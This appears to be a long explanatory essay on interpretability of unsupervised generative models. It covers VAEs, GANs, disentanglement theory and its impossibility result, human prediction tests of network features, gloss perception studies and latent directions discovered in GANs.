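# Do unsupervised generative models learn abstractions that people cannot predict, and would that show generality?

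## What it means for a model to learn an abstraction people cannot predict

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, such as photographs, video clips, protein sequences or stretches of DNA, how to produce new examples of the same kind. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) start at random values and change slightly after each error. Many of these models are trained without labels. For example, a network that learns to draw faces receives only the pixels, with no labels for glasses or the direction of the light. Yet when researchers examine the trained network, they often find internal variables that track such features.

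Most of the variables that researchers report match something people already had a word for. A few surprised researchers, and others have no agreed description. The surprises could be signs of growing generality, because the model has learned something about the world that its makers had not told it and did not expect. They could also mostly reflect how bad people are at interpreting neural networks. It is hard to choose between these explanations while "people cannot predict it" stays vague, because the phrase can describe at least four situations that call for different evidence.

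### How the models learn

*Unsupervised learning* (Graves and Clancy, 2019), a DeepMind essay for general readers, sorts machine learning by where the training signal comes from. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers (this photograph shows a dog). In reinforcement learning, they supply a reward, such as the score in a game. Unsupervised learning uses neither, and the program learns about the data without a particular task. Graves and Clancy argue for it because labels contain little information. A network that only has to output "dog" can ignore the lawn behind the dog, but a network that has to reproduce the whole photograph cannot. The term also covers what many papers now call self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the data itself, as when a network guesses a hidden word.

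A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder squeezes an input $x$ into a short code $z$, or more exactly into a small cloud of likely codes, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a code in that cloud. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The left-hand term grows with the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term grows as the distribution $q(z|x)$ differs more from a fixed bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$. Because of the right-hand term, a random draw from $p(z)$ usually decodes into a plausible new example, and the code can't store every detail of the input.

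A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets two networks against each other, like a forger and a detective in Graves and Clancy's comparison. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise, and the generator to lower, the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

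The generator never receives a real photograph. Everything it learns about faces reaches it through the discriminator.

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a real example, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. The network takes the noisy version $x_t$ and the noise level $t$ and predicts the noise, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many small steps.

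Next-token models split the data into a sequence of tokens (such as word fragments, image patches or DNA letters) and predict each token from those before it. The loss is the sum of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$ over the sequence. Masked-token models, which include many protein models, hide tokens anywhere in the sequence and predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. They are less well suited to generating data, but they also have to learn how the parts of the data depend on one another.

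None of these formulas has a term for glasses, shadows or anything else a person might name. If a network learns a variable that tracks shadows, it is probably because the variable lowers the error.

Most current image generators, the kind that turn a typed request into a picture, are a large exception because they train on images paired with captions. People wrote most of those captions, or wrote the text from which other models learned to caption, so human concepts enter through the words. If a model trained on a million pictures captioned "sunset" has a sunset feature, that is little evidence of what a model can learn from pixels alone. Graves and Clancy treated detailed captions as a richer form of supervision and thought them laborious to provide at scale, but developers have since gathered them from the web in enormous numbers. Uncaptioned photographs also carry some human influence,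 because photographers choose what to put in the middle of the frame, but this is a much weaker signal than a sentence that names the subject.

### Abstractions, and how researchers look for them

Temperature is an everyday example of an abstraction. A litre of room air holds roughly 25 sextillion molecules, each with its own position and velocity. A thermometer reduces these to one number, which reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion. The number leaves out where each molecule is, but it is enough to tell whether ice will melt. Similarly, an abstraction in a neural network is an internal variable that keeps what matters about many inputs and discards the rest. For a generative model, what matters is whatever helps it reproduce or predict its data, which may differ from what matters to people.

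The latent space of a generator is the set of internal codes it can turn into outputs. If each code is a list of 512 numbers, every possible image corresponds to a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Activations are the numbers a network computes in one of its layers for a given input. A direction is a line through the latent space or the space of activations along which one property of the output may change. For example, moving from a code $z$ to $z + \alpha v$ with increasing $\alpha$ might turn a neutral face into a smiling one. A feature is a single internal variable, often a direction, that responds to some property of the input. It can be one artificial neuron, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so many researchers now extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned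 dictionary.

To test whether a network holds information about a chosen property, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the network's activations. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a widely used version. The researcher runs images that show a concept and images that do not through the network and records the activations of one layer. A simple classifier then finds a boundary between the two groups of activations, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is taken to represent the concept. If the concept is "basketball" and basketballs are the only orange things in the images, the direction may represent "orange" instead. The method also requires examples of the concept at the outset, so, as Freiesleben points out, it cannot discover a concept that no person has.

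A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To show use, researchers must change the internal variable and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for calling part of a network a representation of a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's effect on the network's output. A part can meet the first condition and largely fail the second. Researchers matched up to 37 units of one image classifier to the concept "airplane". Yet in the follow-up experiments that Freiesleben reviews, removing concept-matched units reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8 percent on average, although the loss reached 50 percent in one extreme case. These results come from supervised classifiers. Freiesleben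 expects generative models to represent concepts better, because he thinks drawing a thing requires richer concepts than sorting pictures of it.

### Four senses of "cannot predict"

Suppose a model trained only on uncaptioned street photographs has a direction in its latent space that changes how long ago it appears to have rained. Moving along it shrinks the puddles and lightens the asphalt from the middle of the road outward, with the kerbs drying last. If no researcher expected this direction, it is *unanticipated*. Supporting that claim would require a search of earlier work and a record made before anyone looked, such as a list of the features the team expected or forecasts from outside experts. Without such a record, the claim rests on memory, and hindsight can make a finding seem more obvious or more surprising than it was.

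Anyone who watches the street dry in the image understands the change within seconds, as people also did with a direction in real GANs that removes the background of a picture. What researchers expect depends on what they have already thought of, and they can fail to think of something simple. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates, for language models, ideas that people were unlikely to come up with but can follow once they hear them from distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Surprise alone is evidence only for the first kind.

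Suppose another feature of the street model is active wherever one surface overhangs another by a few centimetres and casts a thin shadow. The feature is *unnamed* because no common word picks it out and no image database has a label for it. To establish that, researchers would compare the feature with existing vocabularies and annotations, ask several people independently to describe it, and show that the best available label poorly predicts where it is active. Being unnamed is a modest property, since an unnamed feature can still be easy to describe, as this one is, and can gain a name whenever somebody coins a word. On Freiesleben's definition, a concept counts as human once at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so "smartphone" became a human concept only within the last century.

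A familiar name can also hide how a model's abstraction differs from the human one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a text model whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a passage was positive or negative. They think the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that the label hides, and they recommend giving such things new names. Some words also affect a model in ways that people find unintuitive. In an informal experiment in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers added a new word to the language model Gemma and trained the word's internal code until using it in a prompt produced one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among others. They use the term "machine-only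 synonym" for a word that has this kind of effect on the model but seems unintuitive to people.

A third feature of the imaginary street model is active in scattered patches: part of a hedge, the corner of a van, some sky. People study many examples and still cannot say where it will be active in the next photograph. This feature *fails a prediction test*. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) give the general form of the test in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. A machine concept is any property whose value the machine determines, even one as foreign as "neuron 1383 fires". A person guesses the value for new inputs, and researchers compare the guesses with what the network computes. For a failure to be convincing, the guesses must be no better than chance, and the feature must be stable and must affect the output when researchers intervene on it. The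 last condition is needed because a network with random weights also has many variables that nobody can predict.

Finally, a feature may be *unteachable*. People might practise on the scattered-patch feature for a month, with feedback after every guess and several styles of explanation, and do no better at the end than at the start. Testing teachability requires more than the prediction test. Kim and colleagues suggest a procedure in which a model gives examples and then quizzes the learner to find what they have not understood. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses a classification from the computer scientist Donald Michie, in which a weak learner only improves its own predictions, while an ultra-strong one passes on what it has learned in a form people can use. On this account, the strongest test is whether people taught by the machine can solve problems they could not solve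 before. A fluent explanation is not enough, because language models can produce persuasive accounts that have little to do with how they reached a result.

If even one group of people learns the feature and applies it to new cases, that shows people can be taught it. A group's failure doesn't show that the feature is unteachable, because a longer course or a better teacher might still succeed. Researchers can also try teaching the abstraction to other models. Success there would show that the abstraction is regular enough to pass on, but not that a person could follow it.

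The four senses overlap only partly. People may click on the right part of every new photograph without being able to say what they are clicking on. A feature that people label confidently may fail the prediction test because the label is wrong. Someone who fails after nine examples may succeed after nine hundred, much as a medical student learns to see fractures in X-rays that were unreadable at first.

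### How a prediction test can go wrong

A flawed version of the test can make a feature look more or less predictable than it is. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that pushed its activation strongly in the opposite direction. The participant then saw two new images, one of each kind, and chose the one that belonged with the activating set. Guessing should be correct 50 percent of the time.

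In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the nine activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 percent of trials for one network and 53.6 percent for another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. With the activating images, the first network had scored 83 percent and the second 80, but the second did better relative to its own baseline, gaining about 27 points compared with 23 for the first.

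Their replacement test drops the multiple-choice format. A participant sees a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature, nine natural images that do the same, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each. The participant then clicks on the place in a new photograph where the feature should be active. Across 377 participants and six image-recognition networks, the typical clicking score ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance, so people could predict most of these features fairly well. The sample leaned toward features that mattered for the network's classifications and excluded any feature active on more than a tenth of image patches. It therefore lacked very diffuse features, which are presumably among the hardest to predict. In a separate task, participants described features in their own words. The network whose features they described with the most confidence had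 the lowest clicking score, so their own sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict a feature.

Several other results suggest that the tool can cause people's failure to predict. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that in two earlier experiments, people predicted a unit's activity better from natural photographs than from feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a computer optimises to excite the unit, even though the network was the same. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) set a harder task, in which people predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activity, and found no evidence that the visualisations made them particularly good at it. The variable people are asked to predict may also be a poor way to divide up the network's computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite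 experiments in which features from sparse autoencoders correlated with readable properties of the input but had little causal effect on the computation, and in which the results depended heavily on how researchers had set up the autoencoder. A person who cannot make sense of such a feature may be looking at an artefact of the method.

Tools can also bias the evidence toward familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that probes and similar methods start from a human label, so a literature built on them will contain mostly human concepts whatever the networks contain. This seems right, so the familiarity of published features is weak evidence against stranger ones. They also argue formally that stranger ones exist. If a property is any set of internal states, a network with infinitely many possible states has more properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties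 must go undescribed. This argument is weaker, because it applies equally to the states of a bucket of water. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most such sets are arbitrary and unused by the network, and that whether trained models use any indescribable ones is an empirical question. Their practical standard is more helpful. It requires that researchers can find the variable repeatedly, that intervening on it has a reliable effect, and that attempts to say what it means stay weak or keep changing.

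### Generality and opacity

Generality is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including new ones, with little extra training. It has three parts that researchers can measure separately. Breadth is the range of tasks a model can do. Transfer is using what it learned on one task to do another. Graves and Clancy give the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose internal features also proved useful for recognising whole scenes. Learning efficiency is how few examples a model needs to learn something new. Graves and Clancy report that some scientists think training on a wide enough variety of tasks would give rise to general intelligence, while others expect general intelligence to require more independent learning. They describe generative models as a stepping stone toward general intelligence.

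A model is opaque when people cannot understand its workings with the tools they have. Opacity depends on the people and their tools as well as the model, so a better method can reduce it without changing the model. A model can be opaque even if it is narrow or performs poorly.

On the generality reading, a model trained without human labels finds real regularities that people have missed, and the same ability prepares it for new tasks. If so, features that people failed to predict should be useful on new tasks, and removing them should hurt performance there. On the opacity reading, any large network will seem to have unpredicted features when the tools for studying it are poor. Better visualizations and better methods for separating activations into features should then make many of them understandable, and a model's interpretability should have little relation to its capability.

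Colin and colleagues have some data on that last point, though their networks recognise images rather than generate them. Four of the six were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for reuse across many tasks, and all four had less predictable features than a supervised network of the same size. They suggest that the foundation models may owe part of their ability to "superhuman" features, which are effective for the task but hard for a person to make sense of. This is almost exactly the generality reading. But they found no significant correlation between readability and performance on any of three benchmarks, and two of the foundation models matched a third in classification accuracy while scoring about 8 points lower on the clicking test.

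The missing correlation deserves less weight than the paper gives it. With only six networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between segmentation performance and the quality of people's descriptions was −0.77, in the direction expected under the generality reading. The clicking score had a stronger correlation, 0.91, with how tightly a feature's activity concentrated in one part of the image. That favours a plainer explanation for much of the gap, which is that people find it hard to guess what a feature responds to when its activity spreads over half the picture.

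## Disentanglement and the perception of gloss

Both readings depend on how far the data determine which variables a model learns. In the mid-2010s, many machine learning researchers hoped that unlabelled data would be enough to recover the factors people use to describe a scene, such as the lighting and an object's position and size. They called a latent space disentangled if each of its variables controlled exactly one such factor.

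### Two ways to look for factors without labels

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, changed the training of a GAN so that part of its random input had to have a recognisable effect on the image. They set aside a few of the generator's random inputs as a code $c$ and added a reward for the mutual information between $c$ and the image, which measures how much the image reveals about $c$. In the notation of *Where and What?* (2021), training solves

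$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(G,D) - \beta\, I(c;\,G(c,z)),$$

where $V$ is the usual contest between generator and discriminator and $\beta$ sets the size of the reward. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so an extra network $Q$ estimates $c$ from the finished image, and the loss falls as the estimates improve. The results were encouraging. On handwritten digits, the code separated writing style from the shape of the digit, and on 3D renderings it separated pose from lighting. On photographs of faces, Chen and colleagues found variables for hair style, glasses and emotion. People already had names for all of these.

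The other well-known method, β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes a single number in the VAE loss. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstructions, and the right-hand term penalises any difference between an image's cloud of likely codes and $p(z)$, a bell curve whose dimensions are independent. An encoder that gave every image the same cloud $p(z)$ would make the right-hand term zero, but the decoder would then receive no information about the image. A larger $\beta$ therefore penalises the encoder more for passing on information. With $\beta = 1$ the model is an ordinary VAE, and *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) reports that well-chosen values, usually above 1, give more disentangled codes.

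To see why a higher price might help, average the right-hand term over all the images. It then equals

$$I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes across the whole dataset. Raising $\beta$ limits how much the code can hold about an image, and it also pushes the codes as a whole toward a distribution whose dimensions are independent. Position and size often vary independently in the data, so giving each its own dimension looks like an efficient way to satisfy both pressures.

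Raising $\beta$ also makes the model lose detail. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that it worsens reconstructions while making the codes more conditionally independent. The model first drops whatever changes the pixels least, which may matter a good deal to a person. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) gives an example from models trained with $\beta = 4$ on scenes that contained a cube. Some of them did not encode the cube's rotation, and their decoders drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, which is roughly the shape that results from averaging a cube over the directions it might face.

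### Why the data do not fix the variables

A more basic problem is that many different sets of variables can explain the same data equally well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for any model whose latent variables are independent. Let $z$ have $d > 1$ dimensions and density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

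$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0$$

for every $i$ and $j$, almost everywhere. The derivative condition means that every new variable depends on every old one, so the two sets are completely entangled with each other.

Two Gaussian factors are enough to show how this works. Suppose a program draws white squares on a black background, with $z_1$ controlling the size of the square and $z_2$ its brightness, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

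$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The joint density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so the new pair has the same density. The new variables are also independent, because their covariance is $\frac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Var}\,z_2 - \mathrm{Var}\,z_1) = 0$ and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. A second program that takes $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, rotates them back and then draws the square will produce the same images as the first program, with the same frequencies. But raising $\hat z_1$ by one unit raises both size and brightness by about 0.71, and raising $\hat z_2$ makes the square smaller and brighter. No number of images would be enough to determine which program produced them, and nearly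 any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees.

The proof extends this to other distributions by stretching each independent factor into a bell curve, applying a rotation or reflection that mixes all the dimensions, and reversing the stretching. Suppose an unsupervised method recovers size and brightness perfectly from the first program's images. The second program's images are the same, so the method must return the same answer, which is wrong for the second program.

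A researcher who examined only $\hat z_2$ would find a variable that makes squares smaller and brighter, for which English has no word. But the model would still represent nothing about squares beyond their size and brightness. So a variable can lack a name simply because it combines properties that people name separately.

Locatello and colleagues accept that a model can disentangle factors in practice if it has the right inductive biases, meaning properties of its design or training that favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The usual VAE encoder has one such bias, because it outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of an image's code, with no correlations between dimensions. If the image fixes the square's size more precisely than its brightness, the cloud of likely codes is an ellipse lined up with the size and brightness axes. Rotating the code by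 45 degrees would tilt the ellipse, and this encoder cannot represent a tilted ellipse, so the loss favours the original axes. This preference depends on how precisely the pixels reveal each factor, and nothing guarantees that it will pick out the factors people use.

### How often the usual methods succeed

To find out how well such biases work, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the VAE, including β-VAE, on seven datasets of simple images, such as white shapes, toy objects and 3D models of cars. They trained each variant on each dataset with six strengths of the disentangling penalty and 50 random seeds (starting points for the training) per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors.

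On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. If the data determined the variables a network learns, retraining the same network on the same images should not change the scores so much.

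The researchers also could not tell without labels which runs had succeeded. Quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no clear relation to disentanglement. A setting chosen for its high score did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7 percent of the time on the same dataset and measure with a new seed. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent when both the dataset and the measure were different, where chance is roughly 50 percent. A published example of a clean "glasses" variable may therefore depend partly on a person who knew what glasses look like and picked a run with a variable that matched.

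The measures of disentanglement may also be unreliable. Five of the six tended to agree, strongly on some datasets and mildly on others, but the journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always define disentanglement the same way.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes let a model learn new tasks from fewer examples, as many researchers had expected. They trained classifiers on the codes and divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably do better on this ratio. The test was weak, because the task was only to recover the known factors and few of the models were well disentangled to begin with. Still, the result does not support the idea that a model with more human-like variables is also a more general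 learner.

### Whether people can use the variables

The disentanglement scores compare a model's variables with the factors that generated the data and involve no people. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured understanding by having people operate the model. A participant sees a starting image, a target image and one slider for each latent variable. Moving a slider changes the starting image immediately, and the participant has to bring it to 90 percent agreement with the target. The participant may skip to the next question after 30 seconds of active effort.

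Ross and colleagues compared three models, each with five variables. One used the true factors, one was a VAE and one was a plain autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds its input without the VAE's penalty on the code. The data were either images of simple shapes or line charts that combined a straight line with a wave. Fifteen people recruited online worked with all three models on each dataset.

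| Model | Targets reached, shapes | Targets reached, line charts |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 83% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The gap between the true factors and the plain autoencoder was large and statistically significant. The VAE fell in between, as expected from its disentanglement scores, but its differences from the other two were only marginally significant. People failed a quarter of the shape questions even when the sliders were exactly shape, size, rotation and position. Some failures on any model's variables will therefore come from the difficulty of the task, so a study of strange features needs to compare them with familiar ones under the same conditions.

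In a small pilot where participants thought aloud, one participant named all five true factors on the first question. With the VAE, the same participant worked out which slider changed the size, but found that two others moved the object "in the diagonal way". The VAE had mixed horizontal and vertical position, as in the rotation example, but here in a real model. The participant could describe the result but found it confusing and had to experiment more.

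A simpler test, in which people saw an image and used example images to guess whether one hidden variable was low, medium or high, missed these differences. On the line charts, people were right 81 percent of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65 percent for the true factors, the reverse of what we would expect if the test measured understanding. The autoencoder's examples were so alike that people could match them by eye, while some true factors were ambiguous (a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one). The slider task is harder to complete by matching images, but people can still make progress by nudging sliders and watching the agreement score, so the autoencoder's 34 percent doesn't measure how much they understood.

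Ross and colleagues also ran the slider task on handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors. They concluded that methods which improve disentanglement on artificial data also seem to make models of real data easier to understand. They analysed only participants who matched at least one of seven digits. These were 88 percent of participants for a ten-variable model trained partly with digit labels, but only 42 percent for a ten-variable plain autoencoder, so the analysis probably understates how hard the autoencoder was to use.

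### Gloss, including the mistakes

A model can represent a factor that people recognize even when no single variable corresponds to it. The best evidence comes from a study of gloss, which is how shiny a surface looks. Gloss is hard to judge from an image because highlights depend on the surface's shape and the lighting as well as the material. People make consistent errors. For example, they usually see a bumpier surface as glossier than a flatter one of the same material.

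Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, tested whether a network trained only to model images would make the same errors. They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces seen from above, about half matte and half glossy, with random colours and bump depths, each lit by one of six natural lighting environments. They trained ten copies of a PixelVAE from different random weights. One part of this network compresses the whole image into ten numbers. A second, connected part draws an image pixel by pixel, predicting each pixel from those already drawn and from the ten numbers. The earlier pixels carry local detail, which leaves the ten numbers to carry properties of the whole image. The researchers used no regularisation, so nothing like the β penalty pushed the ten numbers toward independence.

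To find gloss in the code, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of matte images from those of glossy ones. It classified 99.3 percent of new images correctly, nearly the same as the 99.4 percent for a comparison network trained with gloss labels. The classifier also needed labels, but these recorded the physical reflectance in the rendering program, not human judgements. The researchers then used an image's distance from the classifier's boundary as its predicted gloss.

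Twenty people rated 50 new images from matte to glossy. The PixelVAE's predictions accounted for 84 percent of the variance in their ratings, compared with 73 percent for the true reflectance and 40 percent for the label-trained network. To predict the ratings better than the true reflectance did, the PixelVAE had to make some of the same errors as people. Moving its code along the gloss direction also generated new images that observers ranked as steadily glossier or more matte, as predicted.

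The hardest test used 20 sequences of seven images in which the material stayed the same and the bumps grew deeper. The PixelVAE predicted the pattern of human errors with a median $R^2$ of 0.71 and got its general shape right in 18 of the 20 sequences. The label-trained network's median was −1.45, which is worse than predicting the same value every time. The sequences were chosen because the two networks disagreed on them, which is a good way to decide between the networks but exaggerates how much they would differ on ordinary images. On 40 pairs of images that differed in lighting or bump depth, the PixelVAE's predictions correlated with human choices at 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative, a network trained to recognise objects.

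These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem. The PixelVAE was not disentangled in the sense that β-VAE aims for, since its full code predicted gloss much better than any one of its ten numbers did. The classifier could use any direction in the code, so rotating the axes would not have hidden gloss from it. The theorem also allows more complicated mixtures that a linear classifier could not undo, and avoiding those had to depend on the design of the model and the data. A simpler autoencoder, also trained without labels, predicted people's ratings less well than the true reflectance did. The rendered images also helped because their few physical factors varied independently by construction. The result held under some changes to the images, as PixelVAEs trained on two other sets, one of them with ten new surface shapes and 50 new lighting environments, made similar gloss predictions.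 Such agreement would be expected under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same abstractions.

*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026) makes it less certain how much the shared mistakes reveal. It reports gloss judgements from 295 observers on 3,888 images of 36 objects. The observers agreed closely with one another (the median correlation between one observer and the average of the others was 0.86), but their average judgement correlated with true reflectance at only 0.52. A network with a single filter, trained on human judgements, correlated with them at 0.65 on images held out of training. The filter responds to a bright spot beside a diagonal streak. A much deeper network, trained on true reflectance with many additional images, correlated with true reflectance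 at about 0.9 but with human judgements at less than 0.5.

Morimoto and colleagues compared networks trained on human judgements with networks trained on ground truth, so their study does not directly test unsupervised learning. It does suggest that much of human gloss judgement rests on simple image features, which a network could learn without separating material from light and shape. One of the earlier results also suggests this. The PixelVAE made the same errors as people about bumpy surfaces, but its predicted gloss did not measurably fall when Storrs and colleagues shifted the highlights so that they no longer fitted the bumps. People need that alignment to see highlights as gloss at all, so the network lacked one of the constraints behind human perception.

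The researchers chose gloss, a familiar property, in advance, and observers could follow the network's version of it without training. The method was very unlikely to find a less familiar property because the classifiers tested only for gloss, lighting and bump depth. A search for directions that nobody has named has to begin without such labels, as some researchers have done with trained GANs.

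## Directions in the latent space of image GANs

### Units that match labelled objects

Around 2020, GANs were the leading way to generate realistic images, and many researchers studied how trained GANs represented scenes. Diffusion models have since displaced GANs in most image generation, and newer studies of latent space, such as *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025), examine diffusion models. The GAN work is still useful as history because researchers searched the latent space of the same kind of network both with and without labels.

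Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, began with labels. They studied Progressive GANs, which had learned from unlabelled photographs of one type of scene, such as churches or living rooms. In the layer they examined most closely, the activations form 512 coarse maps, one per unit, each showing where in the picture that unit is active. A separate network, which had learned from human labels, outlined objects in the generated pictures. It knew 336 classes of object, along with some parts and materials. For each unit $u$ and class $c$, the researchers then computed

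$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\text{area where } u \text{ is strongly active and } c \text{ is present}}{\text{area where either is true}},$$

and labelled the unit with its best match. One unit in a dining-room GAN scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewing angle.

A match could be just a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also switched units off and on. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished. Switching on 20 "door" units at a spot on a church wall produced a door whose size and style suited the building, but switching them on in the sky produced nothing. These units meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept, because they are active where the object is and changing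 them changes the object.

This method can only find what is in its dictionary of classes. To see what it missed, the researchers paid people to describe each of the 512 units in one living-room GAN in a word or two, with five to nine descriptions per unit. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, but the labelling network had no confident label for 47 of these units. One of the 47 was active on white bars along the top and bottom of the picture. People recognise such bars easily, but the dictionary had no entry for them.

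People did not agree on a word for the remaining 311 units, but these units may still respond to ordinary things. "Sofa" and "couch" would presumably have counted as disagreement, and a unit that responds to two ordinary things could also split the answers.

Searches for directions that started from a classifier trained on a label such as "smile" had the same limitation. Schwettmann's doctoral thesis, *Generalizable Representations for Vision in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describes searching for a fixed set of concepts as the traditional way to interpret deep networks.

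### Finding directions by telling them apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, replaced the labels with a prediction task. They kept the trained generator $G$ fixed and trained a matrix $A$ together with a second network, the reconstructor $R$. The $K$ columns of $A$ are candidate directions in latent space, and $R$ takes two images and predicts which direction leads from one to the other.

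Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random code $z$, a direction number $k$ between 1 and $K$, and a shift $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6, avoiding shifts too small to see.
2. The generator makes two pictures, $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon a_k)$, where $a_k$ is column $k$ of $A$.
3. The reconstructor receives both pictures and outputs a guess $\hat k$ for the direction and $\hat\varepsilon$ for the shift.
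4. The program adjusts both $R$ and $A$ to make the guesses better.

The loss is

$$\min_{A,R}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat k) + \lambda\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.25,$$

where $L_{cl}$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the reconstructor gives the correct direction a low probability. Without the second term, some directions turned every picture into the same fixed picture. That makes the direction very easy to identify, but it is useless for understanding the generator. Voynov and Babenko also had to fix the length of the columns, because very long shifts had a similar effect.

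The method resembles InfoGAN, which also trains an extra network to recover part of the code from the image, but here the generator is already trained. A random direction usually changes several things at once, so the effects of a large set of random directions will overlap. The reconstructor can tell directions apart more easily if each one changes something the others don't, and the hope is that such directions will each change only one thing. On handwritten digits, one direction at first changed both the digit and the stroke thickness, but by the end of training it changed only the thickness.

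But the loss penalises confusion between directions, and directions that are easy to tell apart can still mix properties. In the earlier example of a program that draws squares, one direction might make the square larger and brighter and another might make it smaller and brighter. A network could tell these apart perfectly, though each changes both size and brightness. The method therefore relies on a preference that may or may not favour the factors people use. By Locatello and colleagues' theorem, any unsupervised method must rely on some such preference.

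In Voynov and Babenko's own tests, this preference for unmixed directions grew stronger as the number of directions increased. They used BigGAN, a large generator with a 120-dimensional latent space. With only 15 directions, the reconstructor was right 99 percent of the time, but people's average rating for interpretability was 0.30 out of 1. When there are so few directions to distinguish, mixing several changes into one direction barely reduces the reconstructor's accuracy. With 90 directions, the accuracy fell to 90 percent and the rating rose to 0.75.

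### The direction that removes the background

The best-known result was a BigGAN direction $h_{bg}$ that turns the background white while leaving the main object almost unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it for saliency detection, which means marking the pixels of a photograph that belong to the most prominent object. They generated a picture, shifted its code by $h_{bg}$, and labelled every pixel that became nearly white as background. They could make as many labelled pictures as they wanted this way, without anyone drawing outlines. They trained an ordinary segmentation network on them and tested it on real photographs from ECSSD, a standard benchmark.

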